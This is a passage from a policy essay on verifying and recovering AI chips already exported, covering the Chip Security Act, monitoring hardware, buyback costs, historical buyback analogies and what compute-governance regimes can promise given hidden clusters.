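The Chip Security Act, a US bill, may soon replace some of these inducements with a legal requirement. It would direct the Commerce Department to require ways of verifying that exported AI chips have not gone to countries such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, and by November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

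On 3 December Senator Tim Scott agreed to include it in the final defence bill, the last approval its supporters needed from congressional leaders, according to unnamed people quoted by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet published or voted on the final text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century.

The March version covers chips already sold only if they are later "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred", according to the passage quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger who claims no legal expertise. In US export rules, an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country. An H100 that stays with its owner in a Malaysian data centre would therefore not be covered, but the same chip would be if the owner sold it to another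 Malaysian company. Chips inside the United States would be exempt. The final text could differ, though Eastland's sources described the changes as minimal.

The Commerce Department could choose among several methods, including location checks and on-site audits. Audits would work for old chips that can't run the software, but the bill calls for them only periodically. Rehman argues that they should come at random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections do. CNAS describes a case that supports this view, in which a smuggler reportedly installed 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China.

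The bill would also require companies to tell BIS whenever a method failed to confirm that a chip was still where it should be. This would make a chip's failure to respond a matter for investigators, which voluntary software can't do. The bill would allow, but not require, the department to record the location and user of every exported chip, which would amount to a partial registry.

The department would have up to a year to impose the basic requirement, compared with 180 days in the May 2025 version. If the bill became law in December 2026 and the department used the whole year, sellers could keep exporting chips without the safeguard until December 2027. On Epoch AI's growth trend, and if the United States kept its 72% share of sales, more than 20 million H100e would go to other countries in that time, which is more than the entire world's stock at the end of 2025. Stronger built-in features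 could take until about the end of 2030, because the department would have up to two years to assess them and up to two more to require them.

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued that tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. But Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that it was technically doable, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report. Nvidia's plan to require its Fleet Intelligence software at foreign neoclouds also suggests that tracking is feasible, although it doesn't show that the software would withstand tampering.

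### Equipment added around existing servers

Inspectors with access to a data centre could count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left, even if the chips had no special features. Scher and Thiergart think states could start doing this immediately, whereas most of the technical methods they review need years of research. The cameras would not show what the chips are computing.

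Restricting the connections between groups of chips is one way to limit what they compute. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything outside. Running a language model sends out only text, while training across several groups requires them to exchange adjustments to the model's weights. A one-megabyte-per-second link could carry about 250,000 tokens per second at four bytes each. Sending one byte for each of DeepSeek V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters over the same link would take 18 days, and a training run needs many such exchanges.

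Developers can compress the adjustments and exchange them less often, so the bandwidth limit would have to leave a wide margin. It also can't stop training inside a single group of chips. At the speed assumed for the draft treaty, 128 H100s would reach the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 90 days, but would take 124 years to repeat Grok 4's training run. Bandwidth limits therefore suit a regime aimed at the largest models. They would need only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see the operator's code.

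Inspectors could also require operators to log every job their chips run, then re-run a sample to check the log. The aim is to show that too few unexplained hours remain for a prohibited run. Training to 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 278,000 chip-hours at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip. To rule out such a run, an operator with 1,000 H100s would have to explain about 97% of a year's hours, and one with 100,000 would have to explain 99.97%. Re-running jobs also requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

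A more ambitious proposal would put a second, secure processor beside each AI chip and seal both in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory to compare with the declared job, or control which other chips it connects to. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Because technicians would have to open the servers to install it, the method could reach only chips that inspectors had already found.

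### New chips with built-in controls

Aarne and Petrie would make a security processor standard on new AI chips. They doubt that states could rely on existing commercial security designs, because chipmakers rush products to market and a rival government might have planted hidden weaknesses. Instead, an international group could review an open design, or two rival blocs could each supply a security processor, with the device locking itself if the processors gave conflicting results. As an illustration, they suppose that using two processors might raise the security parts from 5% to 10% of a chip's cost. For an H100 at its 2025 price, that would be an increase from about $1,600 to $3,100.

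They do not claim that new chips would solve the problem of old ones. Under their plan, an international body would register AI chips that lack the controls and make sure that nobody stockpiles them in undeclared data centres. They think consumer graphics cards could probably be exempt.

The number of chips needing this separate treatment depends on when the new design arrives. If Epoch AI's trend continues, the world's stock would grow from about 53 million H100e at the end of 2026 to about 330 million at the end of 2028. Putting built-in controls in every new chip from the end of 2028, rather than the end of 2026, would leave inspectors with about six times as much older computing power to manage.

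## Buying back, moving or destroying chips

Owners can refuse a software update, and inspectors can fit equipment only to chips they have found. Governments could also pay owners to give up their old chips or keep them where inspectors can watch them. Some owners would refuse, but the payments might bring in many small owners who would otherwise take years to find.

### What a government could offer

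Scher and colleagues include such payments in their plan for the draft treaty. A government could buy chips outright and install them in a monitored facility, or the owner could move the chips there and keep legal ownership. They suggest subsidising electricity to encourage owners to move their chips. They also propose that governments buy broken chips cheaply and certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere. Another possibility, which they don't discuss, is a trade-in, where the owner hands over old chips in return for newer ones with better controls or for time on rented chips.

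The table gives a rough cost of each offer for one H100. The hardware prices come from *The market behind AI hardware*, the home page of Stoa, an online marketplace. In August 2026 it showed $25,860 for an H100 and $43,860 for a B200. Stoa earns money from such sales and labels some of its figures illustrative, so the prices are only a guide.

| Offer | What the owner gets | Cost for one H100 |
|---|---|---|
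| Purchase | Cash | $25,900 |
| Storage, owner keeps title | Free electricity in a monitored building | $1,200 a year, plus the building |
| Trade-in for newer chips | One B200 for every 2.5 H100s | $17,500 |
| Trade-in for cloud access | A year on a rented H100 | $24,000 |
| Destruction of a broken chip | A scrap payment | A small part of the working price |

Moving the chips is by far the cheapest option. A government could supply a chip's electricity for free for 21 years before that cost as much as the chip, and the owner could keep using the chip remotely. A hospital or defence contractor that can't let its data leave the building would lose more. If clusters below 1,000 H100e hold 1.6 million H100e in total, as in the illustrative distribution of cluster sizes, housing them would take about 2.2 gigawatts, twice the capacity of Amazon's site in New Carlisle. Scher and colleagues expect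 that moving chips could take longer than finding the large data centres, because states may have to build the extra space. Buying the same 1.6 million H100e would cost about $41 billion.

Trading owners newer chips for their old ones costs the government a third less than buying the old chips for cash, because a B200 has the computing power of 2.5 H100s and sells for less than twice the price. The owner of 100 H100s would get 40 B200s, with the same total computing power and a lower electricity bill. The government would benefit because the new chips support Nvidia's attestation and location software, which the H100 supports only in part. It would have to destroy the old chips, or the old and new chips together would provide twice the original computing power.

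Cloud access suits owners who use their chips only occasionally. At $2.74 an hour, the October average in EconoTimes, the price of an H100 would cover about 13 months of continuous rental. For a university group that runs its chips a quarter of the time, the same money could last more than four years.

Destruction is the only option that removes computing power for good. The draft treaty would require certificates of destruction and ban anyone from salvaging or reselling parts without permission. The ban matters because the memory in a dead processor may still work, and Chinese chip makers are short of memory. As a precedent for scrapping, the drafters cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which made the United States and other naval powers give up dozens of large warships and listed the ships by name. A certificate would similarly need to identify each chip by its serial number.

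### Compensation under the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues don't set a price or say who would pay. For the United States, they cite the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Courts usually read this as market value, so an owner could not insist on a higher price.

Whether moving a chip counts as taking it is less clear. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay raisin growers when it ordered them to hand over part of their crop, even though they kept a right to some of the proceeds. An owner ordered to move chips to a monitored building could make a similar argument. The government would reply that this owner, unlike the growers, could still use the chips.

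The drafters rate buying back chips as very useful to a government within its own borders for clusters of about 16 or 100 H100-equivalents, which satellites and electricity records miss. They rate it as somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000 and of no use for larger ones, which would stay in private hands under monitoring. For foreign inspectors, they rate it as somewhat useful at every size, since a government that buys chips can share its inventory.

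This division makes sense on cost alone. At the B200's price per unit of computing power, buying the roughly 53 million H100e in the world at the end of 2026 would cost about $930 billion, and there is no need to buy the chips in data centres that inspectors can already find.

### The price of the smuggled stock

Buying back the chips that smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025 would cost about $21 billion. This assumes a total of 660,000 H100e, as Epoch AI estimates, and a price of $31,250 per H100, based on the draft treaty's 2025 figure of $500,000 for 16. At the low and high ends of Epoch AI's range for the smuggled total, the cost would be $9 billion and $50 billion. Smugglers' usual mark-up would raise the $21 billion to between $31 billion and $41 billion.

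Late-2026 prices suggest this estimate is too high for a buyer outside China and too low for one inside it. A price per H100e overstates the cost of Blackwells, which give more computing power for the money. Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 and 2025 imply that about 140,000 Blackwells and 309,000 older chips were smuggled. At Stoa's prices, they would cost about $14 billion if the Blackwells are priced as B200s and the rest as H100s.

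In China, the price of a server with eight B300s rose from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to 7 million in April 2026 and 22 million, or $3 million, in December, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), a compilation of press reports. The *Washington Post* found the same price range in a Shenzhen electronics market, compared with $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

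Prices for older chips rose too. In September a complete H200 system cost 5.45 million yuan, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 Approaches 90,000, H200 Buyout Price Rises for Three Consecutive Days*. If it held eight chips, that is about $93,000 each, nearly three times Stoa's price. In October a seller asked 1.16 million yuan for a used server with eight A100s and no warranty (Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 80G used complete system quoted at 1.16 million*). That is about $20,000 a chip, twice Stoa's price.

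| Price used | Cost of 660,000 H100e |
|---|---|
| $31,250 per H100e, 2025 | $21 billion |
| The same at smugglers' 1.5–2 times mark-up | $31–41 billion |
| Stoa's prices by type of chip, August 2026 | $14 billion |
| Asking prices in China, September–December 2026 | about $80 billion |

The last row uses B300 prices for the Blackwells and H200 prices for everything else. That is probably too high, because many of the smuggled chips were B200s, H100s and A100s, which sell for less. Asking prices may also differ from what buyers pay. People in the trade warned that many online sellers are middlemen or scammers (Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*), so a public buyer would have to test each chip before paying.

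A large state could afford any of these sums. At the B200's marketplace price per unit of computing power, the 33 million H100e that the world probably added in 2026 would have cost about $580 billion, although big buyers pay less. Buying back the smuggled stock would cost between 2% and 14% of that. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, Elon Musk said in October that SpaceX alone had secured $40 billion of debt to buy chips and expand its data centres.

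### Objections to a buyback

A purchase scheme does little to lower the floor directly, because owners with forbidden plans don't sell. A group that wants to exceed the draft treaty's training ceiling in 100 days needs about 116 H100s, which cost some $3 million at Stoa's prices, and an offer of the same $3 million gives it no reason to abandon its plan.

A buyback can make secret AI projects easier to find even if they keep their chips. Suppose 10,000 owners have small clusters and 100 of them are running secret projects. If 90% of the honest owners sell, the secret projects rise from 1% of owners to about 9% of those who remain. The buyback also removes chips from the market that a secret project might have bought later. The government could pay a reward for reporting a cluster too, since somebody inside a project might want the money.

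A more damaging problem is that sellers in an open market can spend the money on new chips, so a buyback would just help them upgrade. At the rate projected for the end of 2026, the world adds as much computing power as the entire smuggled stock every six days.

A regime should control the supply of new chips before it spends money on old ones, because sellers could otherwise use the money to buy new replacements. The draft treaty would have inspectors follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, and would halt production wherever they couldn't. Sellers could then replace their old chips only with second-hand ones. The second-hand market is becoming better organised, as SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) shows, and a government could require its operators to report who buys. Compensating owners with cloud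 access instead of cash would also avoid most of the problem.

Government purchases would also raise prices, because the government would be bidding against other buyers. The effect would be greatest where supply is already short, as in China. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price after the crackdown, to as much as $82,000 by June 2026. By December, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), B300 servers were out of stock at some Shenzhen dealers, and customers were buying H200s, H100s and A100s instead.

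A buyer can limit the rise in prices by publishing a price list at the start and lowering it every month, so that owners lose money by waiting. It would have been hard to convince owners of this in 2026, when they gained by waiting. Asianet Newsable cites data from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that the price of renting an H200 had risen 160% since January.

Rules that make chips less useful to their holders work better. After BIS restricted renting chips to Chinese companies on 16 November, owners offered thousands of B300s for sale. People in the trade told CNBC that data centres had meant to rent these chips to Chinese customers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers seek buyers after US tightens China remote-access rules*. The average rent for a B300 outside China fell 7% in about a month, from $7.72 an hour to $7.19 (The Business Times' *Asia data centres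 sound out US clients to replace China demand*). Other causes may explain part of the fall, since rents had begun to slip in October.

Late November would have been a good time for a government to buy surplus chips. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* reports no confirmed buyers for them. Five thousand B300s would have cost about $344 million, at about $550,000 per eight-chip server. Without a government buyer, the highest bid for such a server may come from a smuggler who can sell it in Shenzhen for $3 million.

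Paying for chips can also reward smuggling. If a government paid the Shenzhen price for servers in China, a smuggler could buy one in the United States for $550,000, ship it and sell it to the buyback for five times as much. The scheme would then bring more chips into China than it took out. The government could remove the profit by paying less than the maker's price, or by accepting only chips whose serial numbers show they left the factory before a cut-off date. It could also promise holders immunity from prosecution, which costs nothing and doesn't encourage new shipments if it covers only past ones.

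Inside China, a buyback price low enough to discourage smuggling is too low to attract sellers as long as the government allows the private trade. A dealer who can get $3 million for a server won't take $500,000 from a buyback. Some of the chips are also being sold to foreign buyers. A dealer told the *Washington Post* that Russians and Iranians had been buying Nvidia chips from him for four or five years, according to The Insider's Russian summary of the article. A buyback of smuggled chips therefore depends on the Chinese government banning the private trade first.

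Beijing might instead forbid the sale. China has encouraged its companies to switch to domestic chips, and 方 reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 budgets to them. But Chinese developers still pay extreme prices for Nvidia hardware, so Beijing seems unlikely to let a foreign buyer take it away.

The best approach is for the Chinese government to act as the seller or the buyer. Under a US–China agreement, Chinese officials could buy the chips in yuan, at a price they set, and put them in buildings open to foreign inspectors. The chips would stay in China, and other countries could contribute fuel, trade or access to newer monitored chips. If China stayed outside the coalition, no purchase scheme would reach the smuggled chips, and the coalition could only try to keep their number from growing.

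A state that leaves the agreement could also easily seize chips stored in monitored buildings on its own territory. The draft treaty requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would send its larger clusters abroad or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues concede that they can't readily find an earlier treaty that goes this far, and that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the sanctions. A state determined to build a prohibited system would be very unlikely to give up its chips before leaving.

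Putting the chips in a third country from the start would be more reliable, because the host could confiscate them. The drafters mention this option and kill switches that each side could use on the other's clusters, but include neither in their text. Moving data centres abroad would be slow and expensive, and no great power has agreed to anything like it for its most valuable computers.

### Uranium and guns

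Governments have bought back or recovered dangerous goods before, sometimes in large quantities. In the biggest purchase, the United States agreed in 1993 to buy uranium from Russian nuclear weapons. By 2013 Russia had diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, into fuel for American power stations. Russia earned about $17 billion, or $34,000 a kilogram. That is roughly $850,000 per warhead, less than a third of the price of a B300 server in Shenzhen in December 2026.

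The purchase shows that a rival state will sell dangerous material for an acceptable price if the buyer has a use for it. But price repeatedly caused trouble. Disputes interrupted deliveries in the 1990s, and in 2002 the two sides adopted prices that followed the market. American monitors at the Russian plants checked that weapons-grade uranium went into the blending equipment, but not how much Russia kept, which independent analysts still put at more than 600 tonnes.

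Diluting the uranium made it useless for bombs but kept its value as fuel. Nothing similar works for chips, because any H100 fit for permitted work can also run a prohibited training job. Russia's government also owned all the uranium and had more than it wanted. The smuggled chips are spread among thousands of private holders who would like more.

The return of uranium from research reactors is closer to the problem of chips already sold. The United States had exported highly enriched uranium to dozens of countries as reactor fuel, and about 17,500 kilograms were still abroad in January 1993. US officials tried to account for it that year and could verify the location of only 1,160 kilograms. In 1996 the Department of Energy offered to take back some of the fuel. It paid for the return from poorer countries and charged richer ones a fee. A related programme helped reactors switch to fuel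 that can't be used in bombs.

The department's inspector general reported in 2004 that the offer covered about 5,200 kilograms and would probably recover only half of that. Nobody was trying to recover the 12,300 kilograms outside the offer. Later efforts, together with the return of Soviet-supplied fuel to Russia, have removed or disposed of more than 7,000 kilograms of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium, and more than 30 countries have given up all their highly enriched uranium.

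Checking that nothing was left was easiest for a whole country, because a state with one or two research reactors can show inspectors that it has none of the material, which a country with thousands of small chip clusters cannot do. Reactor operators also had more reason to cooperate than chip owners would, since spent fuel is a burden and an H100 could earn about $24,000 a year in rent. The reactor programme is a better model for broken and retired chips. Second-hand V100s at $60 each come to under $500 per H100e, so a government could afford a standing offer to buy them from data centres and recyclers.

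Australia's gun buyback of 1996–97 bought from private owners, as a chip scheme would. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Australia's governments banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and offered compensation from a published price list. Owners handed in about 640,000 guns for a little over A$300 million, just under A$500 each. The purchase was compulsory, and owners who kept a banned gun after the amnesty risked prosecution.

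Nobody knew what share of the banned guns this was, because several states had not registered rifles and shotguns. Researchers estimated that the scheme removed about a fifth of all privately owned guns. In 2016 Australia's criminal intelligence agency estimated that about 260,000 illicit guns of all kinds remained, and an amnesty the following year brought in another 57,000 guns. The payments did not stop owners from buying again, and imports brought the number of legal guns back to roughly its earlier level, but the ban meant that the new guns were mostly of types still allowed.

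Chip owners are more like gun owners than like the Russian government, and the price list, amnesty and ban would all apply to chips too. But the harm from a leftover gun is limited, so recovering only some guns can still save lives. One hidden cluster can make a limit on training fail, even if the government has bought every other chip in the country. The Australian buyback was also a national law that Australian police could enforce, and no government could enforce such a law on chips held in another country.

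## Setting the aims of a regime around the chips it cannot recover

Registration, software and purchase would each leave some old chips outside a regime. Its designers can still make an honest promise if they first work out what those chips could do. They have four kinds of promise to choose from:

- prevention: nobody can build the prohibited system;
- a cap on scale: nobody can complete a training run above a stated size;
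- delay: somebody could build the system, but only after a stated number of years;
- early warning: governments would probably learn of an attempt before it succeeded.

### From unrecovered chips to a promise

What a group can train depends on how many chips it can connect, so designers should start from the largest cluster the regime could miss. The table shows how many training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, a missed cluster could complete in a year. The figures are based on 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each H100. Those for 2031 are also based on 90% of the chips surviving each year, and they count runs that would produce an equally capable model.

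| Largest missed cluster | 2026 | 2031, with threefold algorithmic progress a year | 2031, with no progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 6 | 900 | 4 |
| 10,000 H100e | 0.6 | 90 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 H100e | 0.06 | 9 | 0.04 |

The middle column is an upper limit, because old chips may lack the memory for the newest methods.

If a government were sure it had found every cluster above 1,000 H100e, it could promise in 2026 that no hidden project would finish a run of this size within a year. It could not promise an equivalent limit for 2031 unless research had stopped, so the promise needs an expiry date. Limiting the scale of training also doesn't limit what a model can do, as Kimi K2.5 showed when it matched Grok 4.

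### How large a hidden stock a regime can tolerate

The same arithmetic can be run backwards to find how many hidden chips would break a given ceiling in a year. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set a ceiling on training. One is Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The other three, all from 2025, are Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

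| Proposal | Ceiling, FLOP | Hidden H100s that would reach it in a year | The same in five years, if the ceiling falls threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 32 | Less than 1 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 320 | 1 or 2 |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 32,000 | 130 |

Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors can find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100e if nobody is trying to hide them. On that estimate, inspectors could enforce only the 10²⁷ FLOP ceiling by searching for buildings, and that ceiling would still permit a training run twice the size of Grok 4's. Enforcing the stricter ceilings depends on declarations, informants and police work.

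Their estimate rests mainly on cooling. A site with 10,000 H100e fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers, which only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have. The chillers at a site with 1,000 look like those on a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this one open study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

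A government can also hide a site. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so 10,000 chips in one corner of a big factory might not attract attention. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

They also offer a rough upper bound. Epoch AI identified the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A single cluster of that size would draw about 1.4 gigawatts, so the bound is far too high for one site. It may be too low for the total hidden stock, because known buyers may no longer have their chips. Megaspeed, for example, is a known owner with about 50,000 chips missing.

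*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets a much higher tolerance than the draft treaty. It covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which limits how far inspectors intrude on ordinary users. Two thousand H100s running for two months perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the draft treaty's ceiling.

Aarne and Petrie would register older chips but tolerate small unregistered stocks. They can rely on new sales to reduce the share of older chips, which would make up only about 16% of the world's computing power by the end of 2028 if every chip sold after 2026 had the built-in controls they propose. Scher and colleagues object that some other plans leave out existing chips, and that plans to retrofit chips depend on finding them but don't include a way to do so.

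The main disagreement among these papers is about how much computing power a dangerous system needs. If it takes 10²⁷ FLOP, a regime can ignore thousands of hidden chips for a year or two. If 10²⁴ is enough, Scher and colleagues are right that the regime must search for nearly all of them.

Scher and Thiergart warn that improved methods of distributed training could let several sites of around 5,000 chips carry out one large run together, which is a problem for any tolerance set per site. They therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. A regime that follows their advice should apply its tolerance to each holder's total number of chips, since a state with twenty sites of 5,000 chips could have the computing power of one site of 100,000.

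### What three regimes can promise

The table compares three possible regimes. The second and third use the cluster sizes from this section's first table, which are 10,000 H100e for a state that cheats and 1,000 for a private group.

| Regime | Chips out of reach | What they allow in 2026 | What they allow in 2031 | What the regime can promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export denial by supplier states | About 1.8 million H100e in China, plus Huawei's later output | Runs as large as the leaders' | No leading run if current trends last, but many models better than those of 2026 | Delay for a rival trying to match the leaders |
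| US–China agreement with mutual checks | Secret sites in both countries, unfound smuggled chips, most chips in other states | Just over half of a run of Grok 4's size a year, by a state that cheats | Up to 90 equivalent runs a year | A cap on scale, with early warning |
| Worldwide halt | Secret sites in member states, small private clusters, old chips in states that refuse to join | The same for a state that cheats, far less for a private group | Less than in 2026 if research stops, otherwise up to 90 and 9 runs a year | A cap on scale, and prevention of larger systems while limits on research hold |

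#### Export denial

Export denial does little to limit what Chinese developers can train now. According to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the number of chips a country has matters less than the number one laboratory can gather. CSIS thinks China has enough chips to match a leading American training run of about 100,000 chips, and possibly enough to keep pace as clusters grow to between 300,000 and 500,000.

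Denial becomes more effective if the leaders' runs keep growing. CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030. Of the 1.8 million H100e in China at the end of 2025, about 1.1 million would still work at the end of 2030 if 90% survived each year, and Chinese developers would have to share them. Denial would be less effective if the leaders stopped gaining much from larger runs, since the gap in chips would then matter less, or if the supplier states resumed selling. The chips that the United States had licensed by May 2026 could alone increase China's stock by up to half.

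Scher and Thiergart think strong export controls, combined with very strong security for model weights, might make an international agreement unnecessary for a while. The US government could then regulate frontier AI at home without worrying that someone else would develop it. This is a good argument for buying time, but it holds only if both conditions are met. Even then, a rival could use open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

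Export denial also sets no limit on American developers, so a promise about what they build would need a domestic law.

#### A US–China agreement

An agreement between the United States and China would bring most of the world's AI chips under inspection, including the Chinese ones that export rules can't reach. Inspectors would still be unable to reach hidden chips and those in third countries. About 3.6 million H100e, 18% of the total at the end of 2025, had gone to third countries, if Epoch AI's country shares from customs records apply to the whole stock.

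Baker and colleagues propose six ways for each side to check the other:

- security features built into the chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence work.

They think a full version of any one of these could verify compliance by itself, though engineers have yet to build or test much of the technology. Somebody has to install the devices and sensors, so a secret site would have none. The security features in existing chips are also too weak to rely on against a state. For chips sold before the agreement, early warning would therefore come mostly from people.

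How much warning workers' reports would give depends on how many people the project needs and how loyal they are. If each worker had a 1% chance of reporting the project in any year, independently of the others, a site with 100 workers would have a 63% chance of exposure within a year, and a site with 10 workers would have a 10% chance. The 1% is invented, and the real figure could be lower for a military project, which would choose its staff for loyalty. But the calculation shows why states can promise better warning about large projects than small ones.

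A treaty is also limited to rules that both sides can check. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the rules considered in negotiations will depend largely on what can be checked, and checks on overall quantities such as total training FLOP will probably not be enough.

The two governments could reasonably aim for a cap somewhat above the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP or so that 10,000 hidden chips can do in a year. If either thought the other could conceal 100,000 chips, the cap would have to rise to about 3 × 10²⁷. That is around the size of a leading run in mid-2026 on Epoch AI's trend, so the agreement would stop future growth but would not prevent a secret run as large as those the leaders had already done.

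#### A worldwide halt

Extending the agreement to other countries would remove most of the places where a company could legally move its chips to escape the rules. It would do much less about secret sites in the United States or China, because a government that could hide 10,000 chips from bilateral inspectors could probably hide them from global ones.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute behind the draft treaty, argues that such a halt doesn't need every state to join, because a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to rented computing power could deter and detect projects elsewhere. This is convincing for new and rented chips, but less so for a state that refuses to join and already owns 10,000 H100s, because that state could train a model of Grok 4's size in 1.6 years without anything more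 from the coalition.

Stopping production would at least keep the hidden stock from growing. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it would be simple for governments to do this by watching a small number of key suppliers. The surviving stock would then fall by about 10% a year.

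A halt can be relied on to prevent only systems too large to train on the chips it missed, and only if its limits on research are effective. Inspectors can count chips, but it is harder for them to prove that none of thousands of researchers has found a better algorithm.

### Breakout time, and whether to scrap monitored chips

The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear arms control, where it means how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. For a state with monitored AI chips, breakout time includes expelling the inspectors, reconnecting the chips and doing the training run, and other states have to notice and respond within that time.

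A state with a monitored site as large as Amazon's in New Carlisle, about 700,000 H100e, could complete a leading mid-2026 training run in about 41 days at the speed assumed above. Powering the chips off would delay the run only a little, since the state could turn them on again, but destroying them would delay it far longer because the state would first have to make new ones.

*AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares chips with the parts for uranium centrifuges. Those parts generally have at least one Western, one Chinese and one Russian supplier, while the chip supply is more concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and three firms make the fast memory. China has a smaller supply chain of its own, so it could probably rebuild sooner than most states.

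Scher and colleagues let members keep their chips partly to preserve the uses of existing AI, and partly because they think the right to own chips under supervision would encourage states to join. They also believe inspectors can track chips and check their use well enough that a longer breakout time doesn't clearly justify shutting them all off. In their draft, they instead try to lengthen breakout time by gathering chips where other states could watch and disable them, allowing limits on yearly production, and requiring both the United States and China to approve any transfer of chip-making equipment.

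The draft has looser rules for transfers of chips between members. Scher and colleagues justify this by saying that AI chips typically last only a few years, so a sale has a short effect. Titan's survival records and the A100s still being rented out in 2026 suggest that the effect lasts considerably longer, and that a member planning to withdraw could build up a useful stock.

A stronger argument for keeping the chips, which Scher and colleagues do not make, is that scrapping removes only the chips inspectors know about. A state with 10,000 hidden H100s could complete that leading run in about eight years without making any new chips, and one with 100,000 would need less than ten months. Destroying the monitored chips would lengthen breakout time to a decade only if no state had hidden more than about 8,000 chips, slightly fewer than satellites can reliably find. Better algorithms would shorten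 all these times.

Scrapping chips early could make the regime less stable, because a hidden cluster would be worth much more to its owner once everybody else had destroyed theirs. If governments choose to scrap chips, they should first find the hidden ones. Until then, keeping chips in monitored buildings with slow links between them costs less than scrapping them and leaves that option open.

### The cost of waiting

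Each year without a regime adds to the stock of chips that a later one has to find. The table extends Epoch AI's growth trend and assumes that a regime eventually accounts for 99% of the world's computing power, which is optimistic given the estimates of smuggled chips. The last column shows how many H100e would have been needed at the end of 2025 to match the 1% that the regime misses, if algorithms improve threefold a year.

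| Regime begins at the end of | World stock, H100e | Missed 1% | Missed 1%, at 2025 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 2026 | 53 million | 530,000 | 1.6 million |
| 2027 | 130 million | 1.3 million | 12 million |
| 2028 | 330 million | 3.3 million | 90 million |

On these assumptions, a year's delay multiplies what the missed chips could do by about 7.5, with a factor of 2.5 from the growth in chips and a factor of 3 from better algorithms. A registry alone would avoid only the first factor, which is less than half of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Avoiding both would require an agreement that also restricted research.

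The share of chips that a regime misses might change over time. It could fall if the Chip Security Act passes or Nvidia's location software spreads, because sellers would then leave better records for chips sold in 2027 than for those sold in 2024. It could also rise. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet, but that governments may begin to build them as they recognise how important advanced AI could be. A state that expects a treaty also has a reason to hide chips before signing it.

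Scher and colleagues expect good on-chip controls to take another two to five years to develop. But they think engineers could retrofit old chips in one or two years if governments were already tracking them. This favours recording chips now, while the seller still knows the buyer, and adding controls later, rather than waiting for better verification technology. A government could start keeping these records without waiting for a treaty.

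### Preparing for what gets through

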